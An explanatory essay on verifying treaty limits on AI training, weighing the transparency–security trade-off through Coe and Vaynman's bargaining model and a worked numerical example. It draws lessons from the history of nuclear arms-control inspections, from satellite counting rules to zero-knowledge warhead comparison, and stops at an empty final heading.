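# Would verifying limits on AI expose algorithms? Know-how and hardware counts in arms control

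## What does a verifier need to know, and what can that knowledge cost?

Verification is how the parties to an international agreement check whether the others are keeping it. States have relied on it in nuclear arms control for decades. Proposals to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by treaty also rely on it, since a government that holds back its own developers will want evidence that its rivals are doing the same. But that evidence may be closely tied to information the rivals want to keep secret.

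Suppose two rival states agree not to train any AI model using more than a certain amount of computation, and one asks to inspect the other's largest data centre, where such training takes place. The state that checks is the verifier, and the state or company that has to show it complies is the prover. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) uses the same terms and notes that some agreements require each state to play both roles at once. If the prover refuses the inspection, the verifier has little evidence of whether it is complying, but if the prover agrees, the inspectors may learn how it builds its models. So it matters whether inspectors need to see the software at all or could learn enough by counting machines.

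Governments have not yet agreed to cap AI training, and neither of two agreements that China and the United States made in 2026 does so. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Two months later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, although neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

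### What inspectors can count and what they have to read

AI models run on chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that do a great many calculations at the same time. The amount of calculation used to build or run a model is its compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which a US commission on economic and security relations with China wrote for Congress, distinguishes two uses of compute. In training, a model works through very large amounts of text, images or other data and learns to recognise patterns and make predictions. In inference, the trained model applies what it has learned to new requests.

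The rest is software and knowledge. Training produces weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and compatible software can run the model. The code consists of the programs that run training and inference. The architecture specifies which calculations the model performs, in what order and at what size. A training recipe is the set of methods, settings, data choices and order of steps that developers use to produce a good model. Architectures, recipes and the ideas behind them make up a developer's algorithmic know-how.

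A visitor to the data centre can count the chips, note where they are and read how much electricity the building draws. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time gives an upper limit on the compute the site can have used, but does not show what it was used for. An inspector can learn the weights, code, architecture and recipe only by reading files or hearing about them from staff.

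A verifier outside the site knows even less. Harack and colleagues write that satellite images show the rough scale of a data centre, and other sources may give an approximate idea of its hardware. But the same chips can do many different jobs, so most details of AI development stay hidden by default. A state can show that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but showing that it lacks one, or that no second team is working elsewhere, may take a great deal of evidence. Counting chips helps because the supply is finite. The more of its known computing power a state has accounted for, the less remains for a hidden project, provided that no factory is making chips in secret.

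The information a verifier would want beyond a count depends on the agreement. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through a demanding case in which the United States and China must declare every training run above an agreed amount of compute and open it to monitoring. To check that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are, what traffic passes between them and what the workload consists of. The answers would settle whether the country had complied, but they could also show how quickly it can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks lie, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable industrial process.

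### When a deal can hold

Daley draws on a theory from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), as do Harack and colleagues. Arming is expensive, and two rivals could usually both gain by agreeing on the outcome an arms race would produce and saving the money. Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals seldom do this because the information that proves a state is keeping its word can also give the verifier an advantage over it. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. They find the common explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state that means to comply could simply let the other side look.

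In their formal model, state A (the verifier) and state B (the prover) bargain repeatedly over a disputed issue. In each period, A either offers a division of the issue or takes costly action against B, which could be war, sanctions, covert subversion or an arms build-up of its own. If A makes an offer, B chooses whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept. B can then secretly invest in arms at a cost of k, with probability λ (lambda) of success. Success becomes public at once, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining. In the AI case, the secret investment would be an undeclared training run above the cap.

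A may or may not detect an investment by B that has not yet succeeded. If B is closed to monitoring, A relies on spies, satellites and intercepted communications, and detects the investment with probability τ_c (tau, with c for closed). If B is open, A detects it with probability τ_o, which is at least as high. Monitoring in the model can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm.

Let W_A and W_B be the values that A and B can expect from a conflict, which depend on B's condition when the conflict begins. Conflict is worst for A, and best for B, once B is newly armed. When B is unarmed, A does at least as well if B is open as if B is closed, and B does no better, because monitoring may have exposed something that A can use. The whole theory depends on how large this difference between open and closed is.

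Take first a deal without inspections. Coe and Vaynman prove that one can hold if, and only if,

δ(λ + τ_c(1 − λ))S ≥ δλ(W_B(armed) − V_B) − k

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. V_B is what B would get with no deal, so the difference in brackets is what B gains by becoming armed. B receives that gain only with probability λ and only in the next period, so the expression includes δ (delta), the factor by which the players discount the future. The expression then subtracts k, the cost of trying.

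The left-hand side is what B puts at risk. S is the surplus from a deal, which is the total value available to both states, 1/(1 − δ), minus what the two would get without one. S is also the most that A can offer B as a reward for good behaviour, since A would be better off with no deal if it gave away more. B loses the reward if its investment succeeds and becomes public (the λ term), or if the investment fails and A detects it (the τ_c(1 − λ) term).

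The condition is easier to meet when A can see well from outside, and harder to meet when cheating works quickly or would greatly change the balance of power. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships under the Washington and London naval treaties without providing for inspection. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and Britain's Admiralty thought inspecting numbers and gun sizes "clearly unnecessary". The same governments failed to limit air forces, because a factory making civil aircraft could soon switch to making bombers. An AI data centre is as hard to hide as a shipyard, but like an aircraft factory, it can use the same machines for permitted and forbidden products.

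The condition may also become harder to meet during a long pause in AI development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two countries stop advancing but keep accumulating compute. A country that starts six months behind the frozen frontier needs 12 months to reach it if it secretly resumes work on the first day, but only 5.74 months if it resumes two years later. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not estimates of what real countries could do, but the mechanism does not depend on them. A country with more compute can catch up sooner, so the verifier has to detect cheating sooner.

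### What inspections change

If A cannot see enough from outside, B can let inspectors in. The deal then has to meet what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement and the security requirement.

The transparency requirement is the inequality above with the better detection rate, τ_o, in place of τ_c. If inspections have taught A so much that it would rather attack an exposed B than return to having no deal, the values of conflict while B is open also replace the no-deal values, both in the surplus S and in the calculation of B's temptation.

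The security requirement is new:

1 + δW_A(open) − k + δ(λW_B(armed) + (1 − λ)V_B) ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The 1 is the value of the current period, which the two states have already divided. The term δW_A(open) is what A could get in the next period by turning on B, using what its inspectors have learned. The remaining terms are what B could get by shutting the inspectors out and starting to arm immediately. Each state will stay in the deal only if it receives at least as much as it could get by leaving, so the sum of these claims cannot exceed the total value to be shared. Every useful secret the inspectors learn raises W_A(open) and therefore the sum, and once the sum exceeds the total value, no division of the issue can keep both states in the deal.

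If monitoring reveals nothing of military use, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempted B is to cheat. With near-perfect monitoring, A would learn of any cheating immediately and could respond just as it would have without a deal. Neither state therefore loses anything by signing, and both save the cost of arming. On this account, the obstacle to arms control is the military information that inspections reveal, and the fear of cheating matters because it makes inspections necessary.

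The result assumes that a willing prover can always make its cheating visible. That seems reasonable for missiles and warships, at least if inspectors may go anywhere without notice, but it is less certain for computation, where a state might hide a forbidden training run among thousands of permitted jobs. The result also assumes that success becomes public at once. This may not hold either, because a state could secretly train a model and use it for research or intelligence without telling anyone. An AI verifier might therefore have to inspect more thoroughly than the result implies.

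### A worked example

All the numbers below are invented. Let the disputed issue be worth 1 in each period and let δ be 0.9, so the total value to share is 10. An attempt to arm reduces B's payoff by 0.25 and succeeds with probability 0.1 in any period. Conflict is worth 6 to A and 3 to B if it breaks out while B is closed and unarmed, and 0.5 to A and 9 to B once B is armed. Coe and Vaynman prove a formula in their online appendix which implies that these two states would end up in a war or an arms race without a deal. The no-deal values are therefore 6 for A and 3 for B, and a deal would create a surplus of 1.

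Watching from outside, without inspections, A detects an unfinished attempt 10 per cent of the time. B then risks 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) × 1, or 0.171, for an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.1 × (9 − 3) − 0.25, or 0.29. Because the gain is larger than the risk, B would cheat and the deal would fail. A would need to detect about 25 per cent of attempts for the deal to hold.

Suppose B now admits inspectors who raise the detection rate to 80 per cent, but who roam the whole site and learn which buildings are used for military work and how B protects them. That knowledge makes conflict worth 7 to A and only 2.5 to B. The inspectors would catch cheating often enough to deter it, but the deal still fails. A could claim 0.9 × 7, or 6.3, by exploiting what it has learned, and B could claim 2.99 by shutting the inspectors out and arming. With the 1 for the current period, these claims add up to 10.29,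 and there is only 10 to share.

Finally, suppose the two states design a narrower inspection that detects cheating just as often but reveals much less to A, so that conflict is worth 6.2 to A and 2.9 to B. The claims now add up to 9.57, and the deal holds.

| | No inspection | Broad inspection | Narrow inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting an unfinished attempt, per period | 10% | 80% | 80% |
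| Value of conflict to A and B while B is unarmed | 6 and 3 | 7 and 2.5 | 6.2 and 2.9 |
| Transparency requirement: B's risk against its temptation | 0.171 against 0.29, fails | 0.369 against 0.335, holds | 0.664 against 0.299, holds |
| Security requirement: claims may not exceed 10 | does not apply | 10.29, fails | 9.57, holds |
| Can a deal hold? | No | No | Yes |

With these numbers, the deal holds as long as inspections raise conflict's value to A from 6 to no more than about 6.68. In practice, nobody could measure this value that precisely, and governments would argue about it. But the example shows that once detection is good enough, designers of an inspection gain little by improving it further if that reveals more of the prover's secrets.

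Daley calls the property that separates the narrow inspection from the broad one "filterability". The evidence of compliance can pass to the verifier while everything else stays with the prover, and the prover can check for itself what the monitors collected and kept. Harack and colleagues observe that a method that showed only compliance would face no trade-off. Daley regards it as conjecture whether the monitoring of large AI clusters can achieve this against a hostile state. Even a series of summary reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, or how reliable a country's chips are. The verifier can also store the data and analyse them again years later with better tools, so a cautious prover will judge disclosure to be riskier than today's methods of analysis alone would suggest.

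### Weakness exposed and know-how copied

The model does not specify what kind of information is dangerous to reveal. In the historical cases that Coe and Vaynman examine, it is mostly information about where and how to hurt the prover. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because the sites they wanted to see included the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and the office that ran his personal security. Britain resisted inspections between the wars partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The Belfer Center's summary of a later talk by Vaynman, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, also refers to monitoring that reveals "other capabilities or targets". Concern about spying on technology is less prominent in the historical record, though the United States worried about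 stealth and radar secrets during the missile talks of the 1980s.

AI data centres have secrets of this older sort, since a military that depends on its chips will not want a rival to know where they all are. But an inspector who reads a training recipe, or leaves with a copy of the weights, also gains something the verifier can use for itself. Algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), so they can be hard to guard. They may also be worth a great deal to a country that is behind. In Gan's scenario, 81 per cent of the follower's progress initially comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, though that share follows from the scenario's assumptions and nobody has measured it. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, and leaves out whatever the inspections might give away.

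Two assumptions in Coe and Vaynman's model fit poorly if the verifier can copy what it learns. The security requirement assumes that a prover can return to its earlier position by ending inspections. That is plausible for a security routine, which the prover can change, or for mobile equipment, which it can move. But the prover cannot make the verifier unlearn a training method, so it would have to accept that loss as permanent before the first visit. The model also assumes that what the verifier learns is useful only if the two states come into conflict. A verifier could use a copied method in peacetime to train more capable AI models within the agreed limit on compute. The balance between the two states could then shift even though both complied with the agreement.

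## How were nuclear missiles counted without revealing their design?

The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) limited their long-range nuclear forces by treaty for most of the period from 1972 to 2026. Each side learned a great deal about how many weapons the other had, but much less about how it built them. One reason is that the treaties mostly limited delivery vehicles, which carry nuclear warheads to their targets. These include intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which sit in underground silos or on large trucks, submarine-launched missiles, and heavy bombers.

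Delivery vehicles are large and few. A silo takes months to dig and stays where it is, and a missile submarine is longer than a football pitch and returns regularly to a known port. Under New START, the last of the treaties, each side could deploy no more than 700 missiles and bombers, so officials could list every one. The count is also useful by itself, because a government that knows its rival has 400 missiles can estimate how large an attack it might face without knowing how the engines or guidance systems work.

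Warheads are harder to count than missiles because they are small, easy to move and usually hidden inside the missile's nose. For decades, the two sides estimated the number of warheads from the missiles.

### Satellites and counting rules

In 1964, the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused. American officials also had private doubts, according to archival records that Coe and Vaynman examine. They worried that inspectors checking re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere, might learn about American warheads and the devices that help them get past defences.

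Eight years later, the two governments concluded the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) with limits that involved no inspections. American satellites could by then reliably photograph Soviet silos and submarines, but not the missiles inside them, so the negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or conceal its forces from them. Satellites only partly explain the agreement, since a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union well behind in numbers, and it had largely caught up by 1972. But the switch from missiles to launchers is hard to explain except by what satellites could photograph.

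Counting launchers had a serious weakness, because a country could add warheads without building more launchers. During the 1970s, both sides added thousands by fitting missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. The two leaders signed SALT II in 1979, though the United States never ratified it. Under its rules, once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several. The treaty relied on test flights for this because radars and ships could follow them, while satellites could not see inside a missile's nose.

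The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same number of warheads. This was easy to check but could be very inaccurate. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, the START I rules put the U.S. total at more than 5,900 warheads when the country had fewer than 2,200 in service.

A counting rule could also require information about design. The START I text, published online by the human rights group Equipo Nizkor, contains a formula for the minimum number of warheads that some new types of missile had to be counted as carrying. The parties took 40 per cent of the missile's throw-weight (roughly, the weight of the payload it can carry), divided it by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on that type, and rounded down. A hypothetical missile with a throw-weight of 1,000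 kilograms and a re-entry vehicle of 90 kilograms would count as carrying at least four warheads, since 400/90 is about 4.4. To check this, the verifier has to know the missile's throw-weight.

### The dispute over test data

Much of that knowledge came from telemetry, the performance measurements a missile radios to its engineers during a test flight. Foreign listening stations could also pick up the signals, and analysts used them to estimate throw-weight and count the re-entry vehicles a missile released.

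In the 1970s, the Soviet Union began to encrypt some of its telemetry. The United States feared it could no longer check the limits, while the Soviet Union did not want to give American analysts more information about its missiles than the limits required. SALT II prohibited encryption only where it impeded verification, so the two sides argued about which data were needed for verification. Under START I, with a few exceptions, each side had to transmit its telemetry unencrypted and hand over recordings, along with the information needed to interpret them.

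The two governments argued over telemetry again when they negotiated New START, which they signed in 2010. Russia was testing new missiles and the United States was not, so a full exchange would have revealed more about Russian weapons. Russian officials also worried that the data could help American missile defences. The new treaty did not limit throw-weight, and neither side needed telemetry to verify its limits. They agreed to exchange recordings from an equal number of launches, up to five a year, with each country choosing which of its own launches to share.

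### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could not verify this well because the missiles were on launchers that could move at night. The United States at first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time. Then its officials began to consider what Soviet inspectors might see in return. Coe and Vaynman write that some called the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA suggested having no on-site inspections.

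The most difficult site was a Soviet factory at Votkinsk. It had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and would keep making the SS-25, an ICBM the treaty allowed. The two missiles looked alike from outside and had the same first stage. Opening every canister that left the factory would teach American inspectors a great deal about a missile the Soviet Union could still build, but if they opened none, banned missiles might leave in the same kind of canister.

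The negotiators kept inspectors outside the factories. American inspectors lived near the Votkinsk factory and monitored its gate, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, built a full-scale model of such a site to test the equipment. At Votkinsk, the Americans installed an X-ray machine called CargoScan. The second stages of the two missiles had different dimensions, so inspectors could tell them apart from a limited image without opening the canister.

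Even this machine caused a dispute. Soviet officials complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the two sides had agreed, and feared they would show more of the SS-25 than was needed to rule out an SS-20. The Americans feared that without the machine they could not tell what was leaving the factory. In March 1990, the Soviet side sent out several missiles without allowing a scan, and the United States protested that this violated the treaty. Within weeks, the two governments agreed on how the Americans would operate the machine, and scanning went ahead.

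### A New START inspection, step by step

START I had already allowed inspectors to look at the front of a missile, but only to check that it carried no more warheads than the number attributed to its type. Under New START, each country instead had to declare how many warheads were actually on each missile, and inspectors could check that number (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2019).

The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* sets out the procedure. Every missile and heavy bomber carried a unique identifier, in effect a permanent serial number. The host country applied it with its own technology, and inspectors read it from a place the host chose. The two countries also exchanged data on their forces and notified each other when missiles moved, so inspectors could compare what they found at a base with a shared record.

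Inspectors named the base they wanted to visit only after arriving in the country. Within an hour, the host had to stop missiles from leaving the base, keep closed silos shut, and make sure nobody started adding or removing warheads. The inspectors then chose one missile for a warhead count.

If the missile was in a silo, the inspectors confirmed its location with a satellite positioning receiver, which the host supplied and the inspectors had tested and sealed beforehand. They watched from within 50 metres as the silo door opened. The host could then detach the front section, which held the warheads, and take it to a separate building. The inspectors followed the vehicle to make sure nobody switched the contents.

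The inspectors checked that the building contained no other warheads, then watched or sealed the exits while the host prepared the front section out of their sight. The host removed the outer shroud and could put a separate cover over each re-entry vehicle and cover other equipment, including the platform that held the warheads. Inspectors could look at the covers beforehand and measure the rigid ones. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to view the front section from a place the host chose, no more than five metres away. If the host had declared three warheads, the inspectors expected to see three covered re-entry vehicles. Afterwards, they could search the building again for any that the host had removed.

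None of this proved that each cover hid a real warhead. Such proof was unnecessary because a country trying to exceed a limit gains nothing by passing off dummies as warheads. It matters when a treaty requires a country to destroy warheads, and it is much harder to provide without revealing their design.

The host could have cheated more usefully by describing a real warhead as a harmless object. If it called an object on the missile non-nuclear, it had to satisfy the inspectors that this was true, and it could choose to do so with a neutron detector. The detector counted neutrons, which the nuclear material in a warhead gives off. The host's staff operated the detector, but the inspectors chose where on the object to measure.

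The staff first took two readings of the natural background, at least 50 metres from the missile's front section, and averaged them. If the average was B counts, the pass mark was

B + 4√B

They then took two readings at the object and averaged them. With a background of 100 counts, the limit was 140, so an average of 128 would establish that the object was non-nuclear. The margin allows for chance variation in neutron counts. With two readings in each average, a non-nuclear object would exceed the limit by chance only about once in 30,000 tests. If an object exceeded the limit, the inspectors recorded the result, but the procedure did not allow them to investigate what was inside.

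The detector was meant only to confirm that objects were non-nuclear, not to examine the warheads themselves. If the host measured an object while it was still on the missile, it could shield the detector from neutrons emitted by nearby warheads. The host could also partly dismantle a foreign detector before allowing its use and impound any equipment that might do something unrelated to the inspection. When inspectors wanted a photograph, the host's staff took it with the host's camera. *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) describes later American equipment with the same purpose.

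### How much inspection was enough?

Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and each could include a warhead count on one missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017). The other eight were Type Two inspections, at sites that held only non-deployed systems.

START I had allowed 28 inspections a year, and critics thought New START, with 18, was too weak. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* lists twelve kinds of inspection and exhibition under the older treaty, along with permanent monitoring at missile factories, and argues that little of that system survived intact. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replies that one Type One inspection achieved as much as two under START I, so the 18 inspections were equivalent to 28. New START also covered only 35 Russian sites, compared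 with 70 in four former Soviet republics under START I. This comparison is fair for the sites that both treaties covered, but it does not answer the complaint about factories.

Ten warhead counts a year is a small sample. If a country had put too many warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would catch at least one of them about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If it had overloaded only one missile in a hundred, the chance would be about 10 per cent. But a violation that small would make little difference between arsenals of this size, so the inspectors did not need to catch every case.

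Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. CFR's *Nukes Without Limits* notes that the two presidents extended the treaty in 2021 for five years, the only extension it allowed. In February 2023, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. He complained that Western countries wanted to inspect Russian nuclear facilities while helping Ukraine attack Russia's strategic bomber bases, but he did not accuse inspectors of stealing designs.

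New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving American and Russian nuclear forces without legally binding limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons in November but made no major breakthrough, the Associated Press reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

### Did states accept inspections only when they were cheap?

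Coe and Vaynman find that most agreements between the superpowers covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself, as their theory predicts. The two sides accepted inspections in the few cases where both thought the harm to their security would be small. The 1963 test ban fits this pattern. Seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have needed inspections. Daley recounts that the Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

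The INF case is harder to interpret because two things changed between the failed talks and the successful ones. Inspections became narrower, and the Soviet Union got a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West. Soviet records are scarce, so evidence about Soviet thinking comes largely from memoirs and accounts of meetings. These suggest that the leadership reconsidered how much harm inspections would do. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986 on inspections of conventional forces, the head of the General Staff objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. He was overruled by the political leaders, some of whom had concluded that the military was protecting itself from embarrassment more than it was protecting the country.

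The records partly support the claim that counting did not reveal designs. Inspectors under New START could count warheads without seeing their surfaces or contents. But the treaties did reveal some technical information. Countries exchanged the lengths and diameters of their missiles, and inspectors could measure them, with a tolerance of three per cent. START I telemetry revealed a good deal about how missiles performed. The public record may also be incomplete, since a country that learned something valuable during an inspection would have good reason to keep it secret.

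### What made counting safe

The treaties revealed least when they limited something that inspectors could count from outside. Throw-weight is a property of a missile's design, so limiting it required data about the design. Negotiators of an AI agreement would face the same choice between limiting objects, such as chips, and limiting properties, such as what a model can do. Counting also has a drawback, as the spread of multiple warheads under SALT I showed. If inspectors learn nothing about designs, they may not notice when better designs make the same number of objects more dangerous.

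During inspections, the host decided what the inspectors could see of the weapon, while the inspectors watched the exits, so the host could hide the design but could not easily hide an extra warhead. The instruments checked only one thing, which both sides had agreed in advance, and were simple enough for the host to examine. Inspectors could also watch a data centre's boundary, but monitoring equipment that processes the centre's data would be much harder to check than a neutron counter.

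Some of these conditions were already becoming less common in military technology. Perkovich argues in *No Losers* that limits on numbers have become less suitable since 2010, partly because more missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. He also thinks that nobody can verifiably limit cyber capabilities for attacking command systems, so states can only make agreements about how they use those capabilities.

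The superpowers also had an advantage that rival AI developers may lack, because both already knew how to build long-range missiles. A leaked detail might have helped the other side defend against a missile, but it was unlikely to let that side build a weapon it could not otherwise make. A rival AI developer, however, could use a leaked training method itself.

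## What happened when inspections came close to secret know-how?

Missile inspectors could do their work without learning how to build a missile. Nuclear warheads, uranium enrichment plants, chemical factories and biological laboratories are harder to inspect because inspections could expose knowledge that others could copy. Governments found workable arrangements for enrichment plants and chemical factories. They have yet to put one into practice for warheads, and their talks on inspecting biological facilities collapsed in 2001.

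### A rehearsal with 72 weapons

In the 1960s, the United States offered to take 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium out of military use if the Soviet Union gave up 40,000. Each would get the uranium by destroying nuclear weapons, and would want to know that the other's weapons were real. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) describes how American officials rehearsed such an inspection at four of their own plants in 1967. The inspectors, nearly all serving American officers, followed 40 real weapons and 32 fakes through the destruction process with four levels of access.

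At the lowest level, inspectors could look at the weapons and the material that came out of them. They judged correctly whether a weapon was real 49 per cent of the time, about the same as chance, yet the visit exposed 34 items of classified information. At the highest level, where they could also study X-rays of the weapons, they were right 81 per cent of the time and the visit exposed 112 items. Classification specialists who watched every step counted these items. The inspectors noticed only 56 per cent of the classified information exposed to them, though a foreign weapons designer might have noticed more.

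Inspectors could learn many of the secrets from things other than the weapons. An Atomic Energy Commission (1967) memo on the test reports that tools, fixtures and shipping containers revealed design information. One team picked up a speck of radioactive material in a work area that staff had already cleaned, and the speck's composition was classified.

The inspectors also analysed the recovered uranium and plutonium in the host's laboratories, where staff secretly swapped samples or altered equipment in 187 of 504 operations. The inspectors caught seven of these deceptions, and a final team of professional scientists caught none. The Agency concluded that a purpose-built facility could protect most of the secrets if inspectors had limited access, but that they would need complete access to be reasonably certain the weapons were real. At the lowest level of access, the United States would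 have revealed secrets without convincing anyone that the weapons were real.

### Twenty-four minutes on a Soviet cruiser

In July 1989, American physicists placed a gamma-ray detector on a missile launcher aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, directly above a nuclear warhead. Radioactive materials emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector that sorts the rays by energy can identify the materials inside a closed object. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had arranged the experiment with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to show that inspectors could check limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea. The head of a Soviet weapons laboratory objected strenuously, but Gorbachev ordered the navy to provide the warhead.

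The detector found uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the materials that make nuclear weapons work. It also found more than the question required. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter, von Hippel and colleagues, 1990) reports that the uranium was highly enriched, that some of it had previously been in a reactor, and that almost no heavy metal lay between the uranium and the detector. The paper nevertheless concludes that the measurement revealed no sensitive design information.

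Russian weapons laboratories later disputed this, according to *The Black Sea Experiment*, a retrospective by Cochran (2011), one of the organisers. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, had started from a library of American warhead designs and worked out which features would best reproduce the Soviet readings. Cochran heard that they had identified the general type of weapon, but he did not think this harmed Soviet security. Still, a verifier with more prior knowledge can learn more from the same data, and the prover cannot easily predict how much it will learn.

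The Soviet hosts had also tried to limit the measurement to ten minutes, and a KGB officer stood over the physicists to enforce the limit. Cochran writes that he and Fetter added setup and calibration periods and collected data for about 24 minutes. The experiment did not lead to a treaty. In 1991, the American and Soviet presidents each promised to remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, but they did not arrange any joint checks.

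### Showing the answer without the data

In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, worked on a way to check plutonium from dismantled warheads while its shape and composition were still secret. Shea (2001) writes in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that the three parties considered every available measurement method and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They therefore chose an information barrier, equipment that measures a secret object but shows inspectors only the answer to an agreed question.

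The host would put a sealed container inside an enclosure with a neutron counter and a gamma-ray detector. A computer would compare the readings with thresholds that were not secret to check whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed mass of it. The inspectors would see whether the object had passed, and a security system would shut the equipment down if anyone opened the enclosure.

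The host had to be sure that the machine would not leak the readings, and the inspectors had to be sure that nobody had rigged it to give the right answer. To satisfy the host, the parties agreed that the inspected country would build and certify its own equipment. The IAEA could test the equipment with plutonium samples that ought to pass or fail, but it could not use its normal methods of checking it. Shea called this the agency's most challenging task.

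The method had another weakness. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, note that once the parties have set the thresholds, the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go undetected. A country could keep a warhead's plutonium core and submit another piece of weapons-grade plutonium heavy enough to pass.

New governments in Washington and Moscow ended the initiative in 2002. They declared it a success and left each country to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA, but those negotiations never took place, according to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), VCDNP's summary of a seminar in Vienna. The project never led to inspections, though *AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur, 2019) records that a Russian weapons institute built a working version of the equipment with American money and demonstrated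 it in 2009.

### Comparing two warheads without seeing either

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a method in which the equipment never records the secret, so no barrier is needed to hide it. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that two warheads are the same.

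If a machine fires neutrons through a warhead, dense parts stop more of them than light parts do. Detectors on the far side would therefore record an image of the design, much like an X-ray. The proposed detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. They need no electronics, and bubbles from one exposure add to those from the last. An inspection would go as follows, with invented counts:

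1. The two sides choose a reference warhead that the inspectors believe is real, perhaps because they picked it from a deployed missile themselves. They also agree on the number of bubbles each detector would show if nothing stood in front of it, say 1,200.
2. In private, the host gives each detector a head start that is the reverse of the warhead's image. Where enough neutrons would pass through the reference warhead to make 700 bubbles, the host preloads 500. Where they would make only 300, it preloads 900.
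3. The host brings out one preloaded set of detectors for each warhead, and the inspectors decide at random which set goes behind which warhead.
4. The machine exposes both warheads to the agreed dose of neutrons. If they match, the detectors show 500 + 700 in one place and 900 + 300 in another, so the reading is about 1,200 everywhere.
5. If the host has removed some plutonium from the tested warhead, more neutrons get through. A detector behind the gap might show 500 + 900, or 1,400, and the inspectors would reject the warhead.

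The inspectors learn nothing about the design from a flat reading because they knew beforehand what it would look like. The random variation does not help them either, because the sum of two bubble counts varies just as a single count with the same average total would. That variation is roughly the square root of the average, so a detector that should show 1,200 will typically be off by about 35, whether the host preloaded 500 bubbles or 900.

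The inspectors' random choice prevents an obvious trick. A host with a fake warhead could preload one set of detectors to match the fake, but it would then need the inspectors to put that set behind the fake and the other behind the reference. The chance of this is one in two, and over five independent rounds it falls to about 3 per cent. With n warheads, including the reference, the host's chance of getting away with it in a single round is at most

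1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

where β (beta) is the chance that a mismatched warhead passes by luck. With ten warheads and β at 0.1, this comes to 19 per cent, and further rounds reduce it.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tried the method on aluminium and steel blocks hidden under a hood. When the pattern of blocks matched the reference, the seven detectors gave a flat reading within the expected error. The test easily detected a reversed pattern, an extra steel block and a missing one. The result was less decisive when an aluminium block replaced a steel one, because a matching object would produce a deviation that large about 1.3 per cent of the time. The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material.

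### Why no treaty has used it

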